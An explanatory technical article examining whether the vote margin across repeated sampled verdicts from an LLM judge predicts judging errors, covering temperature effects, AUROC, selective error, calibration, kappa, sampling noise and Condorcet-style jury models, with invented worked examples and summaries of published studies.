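# Vote margin across sampled LLM-judge verdicts as a predictor of judging error

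## What is a sampled judge verdict, and when is it wrong?

An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to evaluate an output, usually from another language model. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, test software before release and supply the training signal for new models, because a judge can read thousands of answers for a fraction of what human raters cost. A verdict is the final decision from one call to the judge, such as A, B or tie, a number, or yes or no. Some verdicts are wrong, and a single verdict doesn't show whether it is one of them. One simple check is to ask the same judge the same question many times and count the votes. If ten calls split six to four, the result may deserve less trust than if all ten agree. The vote margin is the lead of the most common verdict over the runner-up, as a fraction of the calls. It is useful as a warning only if verdicts with narrow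 margins are wrong more often.

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tests judges on three common types of judging task. In a yes-or-no check, the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with a news article. For example, the article describes a white humpback whale swimming up Australia's east coast, but the summary says the whale was captured off the Western Isles, so the correct answer is no. In a scoring task, the judge rates the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. In a pairwise choice, the judge reads one user's conversation with two chatbots and answers model A, model B or tie.

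Judges also serve as reward models, which means their verdicts become the rewards used to train a new model. A scalar reward model maps each response directly to a number, while a generative reward model, as *RightDiff* (2026) describes it, writes a judgment in free text before giving a preference. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models against generative judges that reasoned before giving a score from 0 to 9 and ran at a temperature of 0.7. The judge in *Grad2Reward* (2026) samples True or False for each criterion in a rubric, and the model being trained receives the reward for that criterion only if the sample is True, so one random draw can decide whether it gets the reward.

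### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. Temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If token A has probability 0.7 and token B has 0.3 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises A's probability to about 0.84. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token.

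When the judge reasons before giving a verdict, random sampling affects the reasoning first. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) formally describes judging as a process in which the judge samples each token given the prompt, the two answers and everything it has written so far, ending with a verdict from a finite set. A call that starts by noting a factual error in answer A is likely to reach a different verdict from one that starts by noting how clearly A is written. Sampling can also have a large effect on scores. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), five repeated scores of the same item had an average standard deviation of 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 1.01 at temperature 1.

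That 0.07 is small but not zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the leftover variation to server load. The load determines how many requests the hardware processes together, which changes the order in which it adds numbers, and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 and found that two runs disagreed on an item between 0.13% and 9.7% of the time, depending on the judge. So one can count votes at temperature 0 too, but the splits come from rounding differences rather than deliberate sampling.

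When the same call is repeated with the judge, the prompt, the two answers, their order and the temperature all fixed, the majority verdict is the one that most of the calls return. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines a judge trial with the same things fixed, but its main experiment shuffled the order of the answers between calls, so its split votes reflect both answer order and sampling. Votes from a panel of different judge models depend on how the models differ, not only on how much one model's verdicts vary between samples.

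### Wrong according to what?

A judging error is a majority verdict that differs from the reference label. Three quite different things can serve as that label.

Some verdicts can be checked against a known answer. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), the judge reads a trivia question and a candidate answer and returns True or False. The verdict is wrong if it disagrees with the result of comparing the candidate answer with the known one. This is the clearest case, but the comparison still needs a rule. The paper uses three: exact match, sufficient word overlap, or another model's opinion that the two answers mean the same. If the known answer is "Nile" and the candidate answer is "Nile River", a verdict of True is wrong under exact match and right under word overlap.

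The label may instead be a human consensus. For the chatbot conversations, Haldar and Hockenmaier treat the majority human vote as correct, so an error means the judge disagreed with most raters. Because raters often differ, the label can rest on a slim majority.

The standard for deciding that a verdict is wrong may also be a measured outcome. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* distinguishes checking that an output meets quality standards, which a judge can do, from finding out whether real users respond as predicted, which takes an experiment. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) compare language-model outputs with the results of A/B tests on headlines from the website Upworthy, which measured how readers behaved. They warn that past outcomes can show that model outputs are an invalid substitute for test results, but can never establish that the substitute will be valid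 for a new intervention.

Whether a verdict is right can depend on the label used to check it. Suppose a judge picks headline A over headline B. Only A states the facts correctly, so the verdict is right by factual accuracy. Three of five raters prefer B, so it is wrong by rater preference. More readers click on A in a live test, so it is right by clicks. A narrow margin in the judge's votes would therefore be a good warning under the rater label and a false alarm under the other two. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives some idea of how much results can differ between labels. Its Llama 3.3 70B judge agreed with human preferences on 84% of the non-tied comparisons in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, but with only 66% of the labels in JudgeBench, which marks answers for objective correctness. The two benchmarks also use different items, so the kind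 of label may not explain the whole gap.

### Scoring the warning

Suppose one judge compares two answers on each of ten items, with ten calls per item. The numbers are invented.

| Item | Votes for A–B | Margin | Majority verdict | Reference label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10–0 | 1.0 | A | A | right |
| 2 | 10–0 | 1.0 | A | A | right |
| 3 | 0–10 | 1.0 | B | B | right |
| 4 | 10–0 | 1.0 | A | B | wrong |
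| 5 | 9–1 | 0.8 | A | A | right |
| 6 | 1–9 | 0.8 | B | B | right |
| 7 | 8–2 | 0.6 | A | A | right |
| 8 | 3–7 | 0.4 | B | A | wrong |
| 9 | 7–3 | 0.4 | A | A | right |
| 10 | 6–4 | 0.2 | A | B | wrong |

AUROC measures how well the margin ranks wrong verdicts against right ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has a narrower margin than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gives 1. The three wrong verdicts and seven right ones make 21 pairs, and each pair adds one point if the wrong verdict has the narrower margin, or half a point if the margins tie. Item 10 has a narrower margin than all seven right verdicts, which adds 7 points. Item 8 has a narrower margin than six of them and ties with item 9, which adds 6.5. Item 4 ties with the three other unanimous verdicts and has a wider margin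 than the rest, which adds 1.5. The total is 15 out of 21, an AUROC of 0.71.

People who use judges usually want something more practical, namely how many errors remain if they accept only verdicts whose margin clears a threshold. Coverage is the fraction of items they accept, and selective error is the error rate among those. (*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) has "selective risk" for the latter and Badshah and colleagues have "false discovery rate".) Moving the threshold traces out a curve:

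| Accept if margin is at least | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40% | 1 in 4 (25%) |
| 0.8 | 60% | 1 in 6 (17%) |
| 0.6 | 70% | 1 in 7 (14%) |
| 0.4 | 90% | 2 in 9 (22%) |
| 0.2 | 100% | 3 in 10 (30%) |

The strictest threshold, unanimity, isn't the safest here because the judge is unanimously wrong on item 4. No threshold removes that error, and requiring unanimity only discards correct verdicts. Averaging the selective error over all ten coverage levels gives the area under the curve. This area is 0.22 when ties are handled as in *ShiftGuard* (2026), by averaging over the possible orders of tied items. An uninformative margin would give 0.30 on average, and a perfect one would give 0.06.

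In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) test a risk score for panel verdicts in this way. On human preferences from Chatbot Arena, their panel's majority was wrong on 34% of all items and on about 20% of the half with the lowest risk scores.

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) points out that equal AUROC values may conceal different numbers of high-confidence errors, which the curve shows. If items 4 and 8 in the invented table each had a margin of 0.8 and everything else stayed the same, AUROC would still be 15 out of 21. But all three unanimous verdicts would then be right, so someone who accepted only those would make no errors.

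The vote share, the fraction of calls that gave the majority verdict, is calibrated if it matches the probability that the verdict is right. We can check this by measuring the gap between vote share and accuracy among items with the same share. The judge is right on 75% of the four unanimous items, a gap of 0.25. It is right on both items at a share of 0.9 (gap 0.10), the only item at 0.8 (0.20) and one of two at 0.7 (0.20), and wrong on the only item at 0.6 (0.60). Weighting each gap by its number of items gives an expected calibration error of 0.24. This figure is very noisy because most groups have only one or two items, and a real test needs far more data.

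Vote shares can rank items well without being well calibrated, and vice versa. Subtracting 0.16 from every vote share lowers the average to the actual accuracy of 70% and reduces the calibration error to about 0.18. The order of the items stays the same, so AUROC and the curve don't change.

Cohen's kappa doesn't use the margin at all. It measures how far the verdicts agree with the reference labels beyond what chance would produce:

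κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge in the table chooses A for seven of the ten items, and the reference label is A for six. Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, and with observed agreement of 0.70, kappa is 0.35. Kappa rises to 0.70 among the seven items with a margin of at least 0.6, so it can also measure how much a margin threshold improves agreement beyond chance. The correction for chance matters most when one label dominates. Haldar and Hockenmaier calculate that two raters who each give the same label 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of items by chance.

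Norman and colleagues report that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Correcting for chance agreement explains only part of the drop, since 85% agreement with two equally common labels would give a kappa of 0.70. The 85% figure excludes items that humans called ties, which probably explains most of the remaining difference.

### Three questions that sound alike

Studies of repeated judging often answer one of three questions and get quoted as if they had answered another.

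A judge is repeatable if it returns the same verdict when called again on the same input, so measuring repeatability requires no reference label. Yagubyan's flip rate is the share of calls outside the majority, which is 30% for a 7–3 split. Ayyagari instead measures the share of pairs of calls that disagree, which gives 47% for the same split. Yagubyan finds that 11 calls are enough, on average, to recover the majority of 50 calls with 95% probability, but the judge's majority may itself be wrong. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer, regardless of which is better, is perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues found a milder position bias in their Qwen 3 8B judge. Its test-retest reliability was above 0.95, but one position won about 69% of the time when they showed each pair in both orders.

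Voting sometimes raises accuracy slightly over a whole set of items. On the summary-checking task, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that taking the majority of three runs raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 59.1% to 61.4% and Qwen 3's from 79.4% to 80.6%. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled a small Qwen3 judge at temperature 0.7 and got accuracies of 0.463, 0.475 and 0.482 with one, three and five votes. They attribute the small gain to correlated errors, meaning that when one sample got an item wrong, the others mostly did too.

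Neither result shows whether the margin on a given item predicts an error on that item, as it must to serve as a warning. In the invented table, the average single call and the majority verdict are both right 70% of the time, so voting gains nothing, but the margin still ranks errors with an AUROC of 0.71. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, found nearly the reverse using scores instead of votes. Averaging eight samples raised their full-size judge's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points, though part of that gain may come from breaking ties, since they counted every tie as an error and averaging broke most of them. The spread of a smaller judge's repeated scores, which they tested as a signal for when to use the larger judge, identified wrong verdicts with an AUROC of only 0.60.

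## How is the margin computed, and how do the sampling settings affect it?

Suppose a judge returns N verdicts on one item, with n₁ votes for the most common verdict and n₂ for the runner-up. Four summaries of the count are common:

- vote share = n₁ / N
- vote margin = (n₁ − n₂) / N
- flip rate = 1 − n₁ / N
- entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the fraction of votes for verdict i

*Mirror-Consistency* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses the share and the margin, which it calls "Agree" and "First-Second-Distance", to rate a model's confidence in its own answers. Yagubyan uses the flip rate and entropy for judges. Entropy, in bits, is 0 for a unanimous vote, 1 for an even split between two verdicts and about 1.58 for an even split among three.

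If A and B are the only options, the runner-up gets every vote that the leader doesn't, so the margin is twice the leader's share, minus one. A share of 0.9 gives a margin of 0.8. Entropy falls steadily as the share rises from 0.5 to 1. All four measures therefore rank the items in the same order of doubt, so AUROC and the coverage curve are the same for each.

Calibration does depend on whether the vote share or the margin is used, because it compares that value directly with accuracy. Huang and colleagues sampled 20 answers per problem on a set of school maths problems. GPT-3.5-turbo had a calibration error of 0.081 with the share and 0.170 with the margin, while Qwen-turbo had 0.154 with the share and 0.127 with the margin. The margin can never exceed the share, so it tends to be better calibrated for models whose vote shares are higher than their accuracy.

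A tie option breaks the equivalence. Here are four ways that nine votes could fall:

| Votes (A–B–tie) | Share | Margin | Flip rate | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0–0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5–4–0 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| 5–2–2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| 4–3–2 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 1.53 |

A 5–4–0 split is more doubtful than 5–2–2 by margin, less doubtful by entropy, and equally doubtful by share. The margin is the natural choice for judging how easily a few more calls could overturn the majority, since it measures the lead directly. But it treats a tie vote as a third, unrelated option, although a tie arguably lies halfway between A and B.

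With three options, the flip rate can also exceed 50%. On one reasoning question reported by Yagubyan, the leading verdict got 22 of the 50 votes, giving a flip rate of 56%. This was possible only because ties counted as a third outcome. Yagubyan describes the result as worse than an even split, but the runner-up must have had between 14 and 22 votes, so the margin was between 0 and 0.16.

### Sampled scores

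Counting votes works badly when the judge gives scores, because it treats 7 and 8 as no closer than 7 and 1. The scores 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and the scores 7, 7, 7, 1, 1 both split three to two, for a margin of 0.2. The usual alternative is the standard deviation:

SD = √( Σ (xᵢ − mean)² / (N − 1) )

This gives 0.55 for the first set and 3.29 for the second.

The standard deviation of the scores doesn't measure whether the calls agree on the decision. Suppose an answer passes with a score of 5 or more. The scores 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 have a standard deviation of only 0.55, but two of the five calls fail the answer. The scores 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 have a standard deviation of 1.58, and every call passes it. The standard deviation also doesn't distinguish scores spread over a range from scores split between two opposite readings of the answer. And a judge that scores an answer two points too high on every call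 has a standard deviation of zero.

When the judge scores two answers separately, a closer equivalent of the vote margin is the chance that a random score for A beats a random score for B, minus the chance of the reverse. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) call this the probability of superiority in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, although it is a difference between two probabilities. If A's sampled scores are 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and B's are 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, there are 25 pairs. A wins 15, B wins 2 and 8 are ties, so the margin is (15 − 2)/25, or 0.52.

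Wang and colleagues computed the margin from the probabilities that the judge assigned to each score from 1 to 9, instead of from samples. With GPT-4o as judge, this method picked the answer that humans preferred on 87.8% of RewardBench, a set of labelled answer pairs. Comparing only the most probable score for each answer was right on 84.0%. Much of the difference came from the 17% of pairs where both answers had the same most probable score, because the rest of the distribution often still favoured the right answer.

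### How many votes are enough?

With two options, five votes can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the margin is 1.0, 0.6 or 0.2. Thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6 therefore accept the same items. The margin can take six values with eleven votes and two options, and five values with five votes and an added tie option.

The votes are also a small sample of the verdicts the judge might have given. If the vote is 4–1 for A, an exact 95% confidence interval (the Clopper–Pearson interval) for the probability that the next call returns A runs from 28% to 99%. At the lower limit, only 2.5% of sets of five calls would give A four or more votes. Expressed as A's lead over B, the interval runs from −0.43 to +0.99, so the judge might well favour B over a longer run. For the same 80% share, the interval narrows to 44–97% with ten votes and 66–90% with fifty. Even for a 5–0 vote, the lower limit is only 48%.

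These intervals describe how the judge would answer over repeated calls, not whether its verdict is right. They also assume that the calls are independent. If a system returns a stored copy of its first reply or reuses the same random seed, ten matching votes may effectively be a single vote.

For two options, the standard error of the lead is

2 × √( p(1 − p) / N )

where p is the probability of a vote for A. At p = 0.5 this is simply 1/√N, or 0.45 for five calls, 0.30 for eleven and 0.14 for fifty.

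The sampled margin is biased upward as well as noisy. It measures the lead of whichever verdict is ahead, so when a judge is evenly split, luck in either direction widens it. The true margin is then 0, but five calls come out 3–2 in 62.5% of cases, 4–1 in 31.25% and 5–0 in 6.25%, for an average margin of 0.375. With ten calls the average is still 0.25. Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, proves that with two options, the observed flip rate understates the true one by at most 1/√(2πN) on average. The margin is one minus twice the flip rate, so on average it can be too wide by up to twice that amount. The bias is largest for evenly split items, which a narrow margin is meant to identify.

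Nowak also works out how to divide a fixed number of calls, B, among items when estimating a judge's average flip rate. The error bound is smallest with about √(πB/8) items and √(8B/π) calls on each, so 1,000 calls would go to 20 items with 50 calls each. A test of whether the margin predicts errors should probably use many more items and fewer calls on each, because each item gives only one majority verdict, right or wrong, however many times the judge sees it.

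Yagubyan's study comes close to Nowak's split. It uses 29 pairs of answers to questions in ten categories. Each pair has one answer by GPT-4o-mini and one by GPT-4o, and Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were good. Two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1. The mean flip rate was 13.6%.

Few pairs were close to that average. The median flip rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in all 50 calls on eight pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight pairs.

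Yagubyan then drew random subsets of the 50 votes to see how often a smaller vote reached the same verdict. A single call did so 86.6% of the time. Three calls were enough to reach 90% on average, and eleven to reach 95%. The 15 pairs with a mean flip rate of 10% or more needed 15 calls to reach 90% and more than 50 to reach 95%.

That steep rise is expected because the number of calls needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the true margin. If a judge's true split is 60–40, it takes about 65 calls to have a 95% chance that the majority falls on the true leader, and at 55–45 it takes about 270. The 50-call verdict that Yagubyan used as a standard is therefore uncertain on the closest pairs. Yagubyan advises making 5 to 10 calls on every comparison and 20 to 50 on the ambiguous ones, which puts most of the calls where the count is least certain.

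The study had no reference labels, so it measures the stability of verdicts rather than error. The 13.6 outcomes that Yagubyan calls "incorrect" in a 100-question benchmark are votes that differ from the judge's own majority verdict.

The judges also scored each answer separately 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. Repeated scores of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60, while the average gap between the two answers was 0.19 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Scoring each answer only once can easily rank them in the wrong order, because the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of about 0.85. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice can produce a winner even when the scores hardly differ. The difference may be small partly because both answers averaged above 9 out of 10, which left little room for their scores to differ.

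The margin depends on the prompt as well as the judge, so a threshold chosen under one prompt may not suit another. Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning and reran ten of the questions with 20 calls each. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, and the flip rate moved by 13.4 percentage points on average.

### What temperature does to the margin

For a judge that answers without reasoning first, odds of 4 to 1 for A over B at temperature 1 become 16 to 1 at temperature 0.5, which raises the true margin from 0.60 to 0.88. At temperature 2 the odds become 2 to 1, and the true margin falls to 0.33. Changing the temperature doesn't change which answer leads or the order of items by margin, so with unlimited calls, any temperature above zero would rank the items equally well.

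With ten calls the choice matters. Take two items, one where the judge picks A with probability 0.6 at temperature 1 and one where it picks A with probability 0.9:

| Temperature | True margin, first item | True margin, second item | Chance of a unanimous vote, first item | Chance of a unanimous vote, second item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 84% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.6% | 35% |
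| 3 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.2% | 2% |

At temperature 0.1, both items will usually come out 10–0, so their margins no longer differ. At temperature 3, both are closer to an even split, and the gap between their true margins is about the size of the sampling noise. Temperature 1 separates them best of the three. The best setting for a real judge depends on how lopsided its probabilities are before temperature scaling.

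Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran the largest of the temperature tests. They used 350 MT-Bench questions with human labels and 150 harder exam questions on which GPT-5.4 supplied the labels, and ran each condition ten times at six temperatures from 0.01 to 3. Agreement is the fraction of verdicts that match the label, and consistency is the fraction of successive runs that give the same verdict. These are the results for pairwise choices on MT-Bench, at temperatures 0.01, 1 and 3:

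| Judge and prompt | Agreement | Consistency | Unreadable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B, verdict only | 0.61, 0.62, 0.59 | 0.98, 0.96, 0.84 | 0%, 0%, 7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, reasoning first | 0.59, 0.59, 0.53 | 0.94, 0.90, 0.66 | 4%, 6%, 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B, verdict only | 0.59, 0.59, 0.58 | 1.00, 0.99, 0.93 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, reasoning first | 0.56, 0.56, 0.55 | 0.99, 0.96, 0.86 | 0%, 0%, 7% |

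Higher temperature makes the votes split more but hardly changes how often they are right. Agreement would have dropped further if the extra flips had fallen mostly on items the judge used to get right. Part of the drop at temperature 3 comes from replies in the wrong format, which count as disagreements. When Gemma answers without reasoning, its verdicts are so repeatable, even at temperature 1, that ten votes would be unanimous on nearly every item, and the margin could flag very few of its errors.

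The margin also depends on how unreadable replies are counted. If ten calls give five votes for A, two for B and three unreadable replies, the margin is 0.43 among the readable votes and 0.30 among all ten calls. Comparisons of margins across temperatures should use one rule, chosen beforehand.

Other studies also find that temperature has little effect on accuracy. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reran Llama and Gemini judges at temperatures from 0.1 to 1, and their agreement with human scores barely changed. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, the rank correlation between the average score and the true level stayed at about 0.88 even as the spread of repeated scores rose from 0.07 to 1.01. That test had only 30 items at three widely separated levels, so the items were easy to rank. Still, a standard deviation of 0.6 would have been ordinary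 at temperature 0.5 and exceptional at temperature 0, so a threshold set for one temperature can't be used at the other.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that temperature had little effect on how unstable a judge's preferences were within a pair. On hard items, between temperatures 0.1 and 0.9, its instability measure stayed between 0.378 and 0.379 for a small Qwen3 judge and went from 0.405 to 0.415 for a larger one. Because the instability is large and barely changes with temperature, it probably comes mostly from something other than random sampling, such as the order of the answers. Repeating an identical call wouldn't reveal instability from such a source.

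### Votes at temperature zero

At temperature 0, the remaining splits come mainly from rounding, as Thinking Machines explained, and rounding can only change a verdict when two options are almost level. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), which tests safety judges, similarly argues that a vote that changes between runs may mean the judge rates the two answers about equally safe. On this account, a split at temperature 0 suggests a near tie, but a unanimous vote is little evidence of a strong preference, because a judge with a 60–40 preference at temperature 1 will usually be unanimous at temperature 0.

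In Yagubyan's test, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the mean flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. These figures somewhat exaggerate the drop, because the runs at temperature 0 had only 10 calls per pair, and flip rates are underestimated more when there are fewer calls. One pair still had a flip rate of 50% at temperature 0. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to rounding and similar effects in OpenAI's systems. But if these runs also shuffled the order of the answers, as the main ones did, a judge that always prefers the first answer would produce the same 50%.

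Some developers sample at temperature 1 without meaning to. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined a safety-testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute whose code never set the judge's temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, the pass-or-fail verdicts on borderline items disagreed up to about half the time. Setting the temperature to 0 helped, but one or two of seven borderline items still flipped, even when Tamba restricted the model to its single most probable token at each step. A user who ran the tool once would have seen only a pass or fail for each item, with no sign of this disagreement.

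### Why the samples must include the reasoning

When a judge reasons before giving its verdict, the reasoning usually determines the verdict. Suppose that the reasoning favours A in 60% of calls and B in 40%, and that the verdict matches the reasoning 98% of the time. Over many full calls, A gets 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 59.6% of the votes, a margin of about 0.19.

Suppose someone makes one call and reads the probability the model gives to the word "A" at the end. It will be 98% or 2%, depending on which reasoning the model wrote, and both look nearly certain. Sampling only the final verdict ten times after the same reasoning doesn't help, since all ten votes will agree about 82% of the time.

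The variance of the verdict (counting A as 1 and B as 0) splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance given the reasoning + variance between lines of reasoning

In this example the total is 0.241, with 0.020 from the final step and 0.221 from the reasoning. A token probability read after a single chain of reasoning captures only the 0.020, about 8% of the total. The judge has to reason from scratch for each vote to capture the rest.

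Wang and colleagues measured how much reasoning narrows the distribution of final verdicts. Their judges wrote one explanation, always choosing the most probable next token, and the researchers then read the probabilities of the possible verdicts at temperature 1. They rescaled the verdicts to between 0 and 1 and computed the standard deviation of the distribution. For GPT-4o choosing between two answers on RewardBench, the standard deviation was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with reasoning. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.318 to 0.215. The standard deviation was smaller with reasoning in all twelve combinations of judge, task format and benchmark.

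When the judges gave scores and Wang and colleagues compared the average scores, leaving out the reasoning usually improved accuracy, even though reasoning narrowed the distribution. Llama 3.1 8B, scoring each answer separately, went from 72.7% with reasoning to 79.3% without it. When the judges instead chose directly between two answers, reasoning raised Llama's accuracy from 68.6% to 74.2%, though it slightly lowered GPT-4o's on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that smaller models need the reasoning to make a direct comparison, and that this gain outweighs the loss of information about near misses.

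Li and colleagues found that judges were less consistent when they reasoned first. At temperature 1, consistency on MT-Bench comparisons fell from 0.96 to 0.90 for Qwen3-Next and from 0.99 to 0.96 for Gemma. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' result because the two studies measure different parts of the variance. Wang and colleagues held one line of reasoning fixed and found that little uncertainty remained in the verdict. Li and colleagues let the judge reason again each time, and different reasoning sometimes led to a different verdict. Wang and colleagues say they did not try combining many reasoning runs, so their results don't show that a vote share over full calls would be equally narrow.

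### When the provider fixes the settings

With many recent models, users can no longer choose how the judge samples. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can fail if they set a temperature. Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers, and users can adjust the amount of reasoning but can't turn it off. Google tells developers to remove temperature settings from requests to its newest Flash and Flash-Lite models. One of these models ignores any custom temperature, according to its entry, Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. Ignoring the setting is riskier than returning an error, because a developer who asks for temperature 0 may believe that sampling is off.

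OpenAI's GPT-5 series has had similar limits. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer found that GPT-5 nano accepts no temperature except 1. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message that token probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models, although one participant got some from GPT-5.1. Where users can neither set the temperature nor get token probabilities, repeated full calls at the provider's default temperature are the main way left to see how divided a judge is. If a judge's verdicts are nearly unanimous on every item at that default, extra calls will uncover few additional splits.

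## Why would a narrow margin point to an error?

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet imagined jurors who vote independently on a yes-or-no question, each with the same better-than-even chance of being right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, the majority's chance of being right then rises toward one as the jury grows. Repeated calls to an LLM judge can be treated as the jurors, with p as the probability that any one call is right.

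Condorcet's theorem gives the majority's accuracy before anyone counts the votes. The same assumptions also say how far to trust a particular count. Suppose h calls give the leading verdict and k give the other, a lead of d = h − k votes. Either the h calls are right and the k calls wrong, or the reverse. The probabilities of these two cases are proportional to

leader right: pʰ(1 − p)ᵏ

leader wrong: pᵏ(1 − p)ʰ

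Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives

P(leader right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ)

If each call is right with probability p = 0.7 and the vote is 8–6, the lead is 2 and the majority is right with probability 1/(1 + (0.3/0.7)²), or 84.5%. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) use this example in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* and compare it with the 93.8% average accuracy of a majority of 14 such calls. The narrow count therefore lowers the chance that the majority is right by about nine percentage points. A 10–4 vote would raise it to 99.4%.

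A majority that leads by one vote is correct with probability exactly p, the same as a single call. In a 3–2 split, for example, two votes on each side cancel out, leaving one. Under this model, a narrow margin means less confidence, but the majority is still more likely to be right than wrong.

The formula assumes that both answers are equally likely to be right before any votes are counted. If A is the right answer on 80% of items, the formula should include that base rate. With p = 0.7, a two-vote lead is then right about 96% of the time when it favors A, but only about 58% of the time when it favors B.

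In Condorcet's model, the probability that the majority verdict is right also depends on the lead in votes, not on the lead as a fraction of the calls. List (2004) examines this property in *On the significance of the absolute margin*. If each call is right with probability p = 0.7, a 3–0 vote and a 26–23 vote are both right 92.7% of the time, although their vote margins are 1.0 and 0.06.

The oddity comes from assuming that p is known. A judge with p = 0.7 would usually get about 34 of 49 calls right, so a 26–23 count suggests that p is nearer one half. Romeijn and Atkinson show in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence* that when p is unknown, the probability that the verdict is right depends on the number of votes as well as the lead. If every value of p from 0.5 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the 3–0 verdict is right 94% of the time and the 26–23 verdict only 66%.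 The vote lead and the vote margin can rank items differently only when some items get more calls than others.

### When some items have p below one half

A real judge's accuracy, p, varies from item to item. It might be right on 95% of calls when one answer contains an obvious mistake, 60% when the answers are close, and 10% when the worse answer contains a false claim that the judge usually believes. The p for each item also depends on the judge, the prompt and the temperature.

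More calls on an item show how often the judge picks A. Suppose it picks A 90% of the time. The probability p that a call is correct is then 0.9 if A is the right answer and 0.1 if B is. The votes look the same either way, with five calls unanimous 59% of the time. Even a thousand calls would show only that p is about 0.4 away from one half, not which side it is on. Sasahara and colleagues call a split "side-blind" for this reason. They point out that the binomial model fits repeated sampling from one fixed model exactly, including on items where the model is usually wrong.

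So the margin can carry information about errors only through the mix of items. If a judge has nine items with p = 0.9 for every item with p = 0.1, then a 90–10 split is right nine times out of ten. With unlimited votes, the error rate at a margin m is

items with p = (1 − m)/2, divided by all items with p = (1 − m)/2 or p = (1 + m)/2

A narrow margin points to an error if this fraction falls as m grows. The fraction is usually close to one half when m is small, because a judge that has items with p = 0.51 probably has about as many with p = 0.49. When m is large, it depends mainly on how many items the judge consistently gets wrong.

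### A hundred items with five votes each

Here is an invented mixture. A judge has p = 0.95 on 70 items, p = 0.6 on 15 and p = 0.1 on the remaining 15. A single call is right 77% of the time. With five calls per item, the expected results are:

| Vote | Items | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 64.3 | 55.3 | 9.0 | 14% |
| 4–1 | 24.2 | 18.1 | 6.1 | 25% |
| 3–2 | 11.4 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 40% |

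About 36 items have a split vote, and 30% of those verdicts are wrong, roughly twice the rate among the unanimous ones. The margin predicts errors here with an AUROC of 0.63. But rechecking every split verdict would still miss 46% of the errors, because those come from unanimous votes.

The errors have two causes. On about 5 of the 100 items, p is above one half but the majority is wrong by chance. These votes are split 97% of the time, so the margin flags nearly all of these errors. On about 15 items, p is 0.1 and the majority is wrong because the judge usually gets the item wrong. Three in five of those votes are unanimous.

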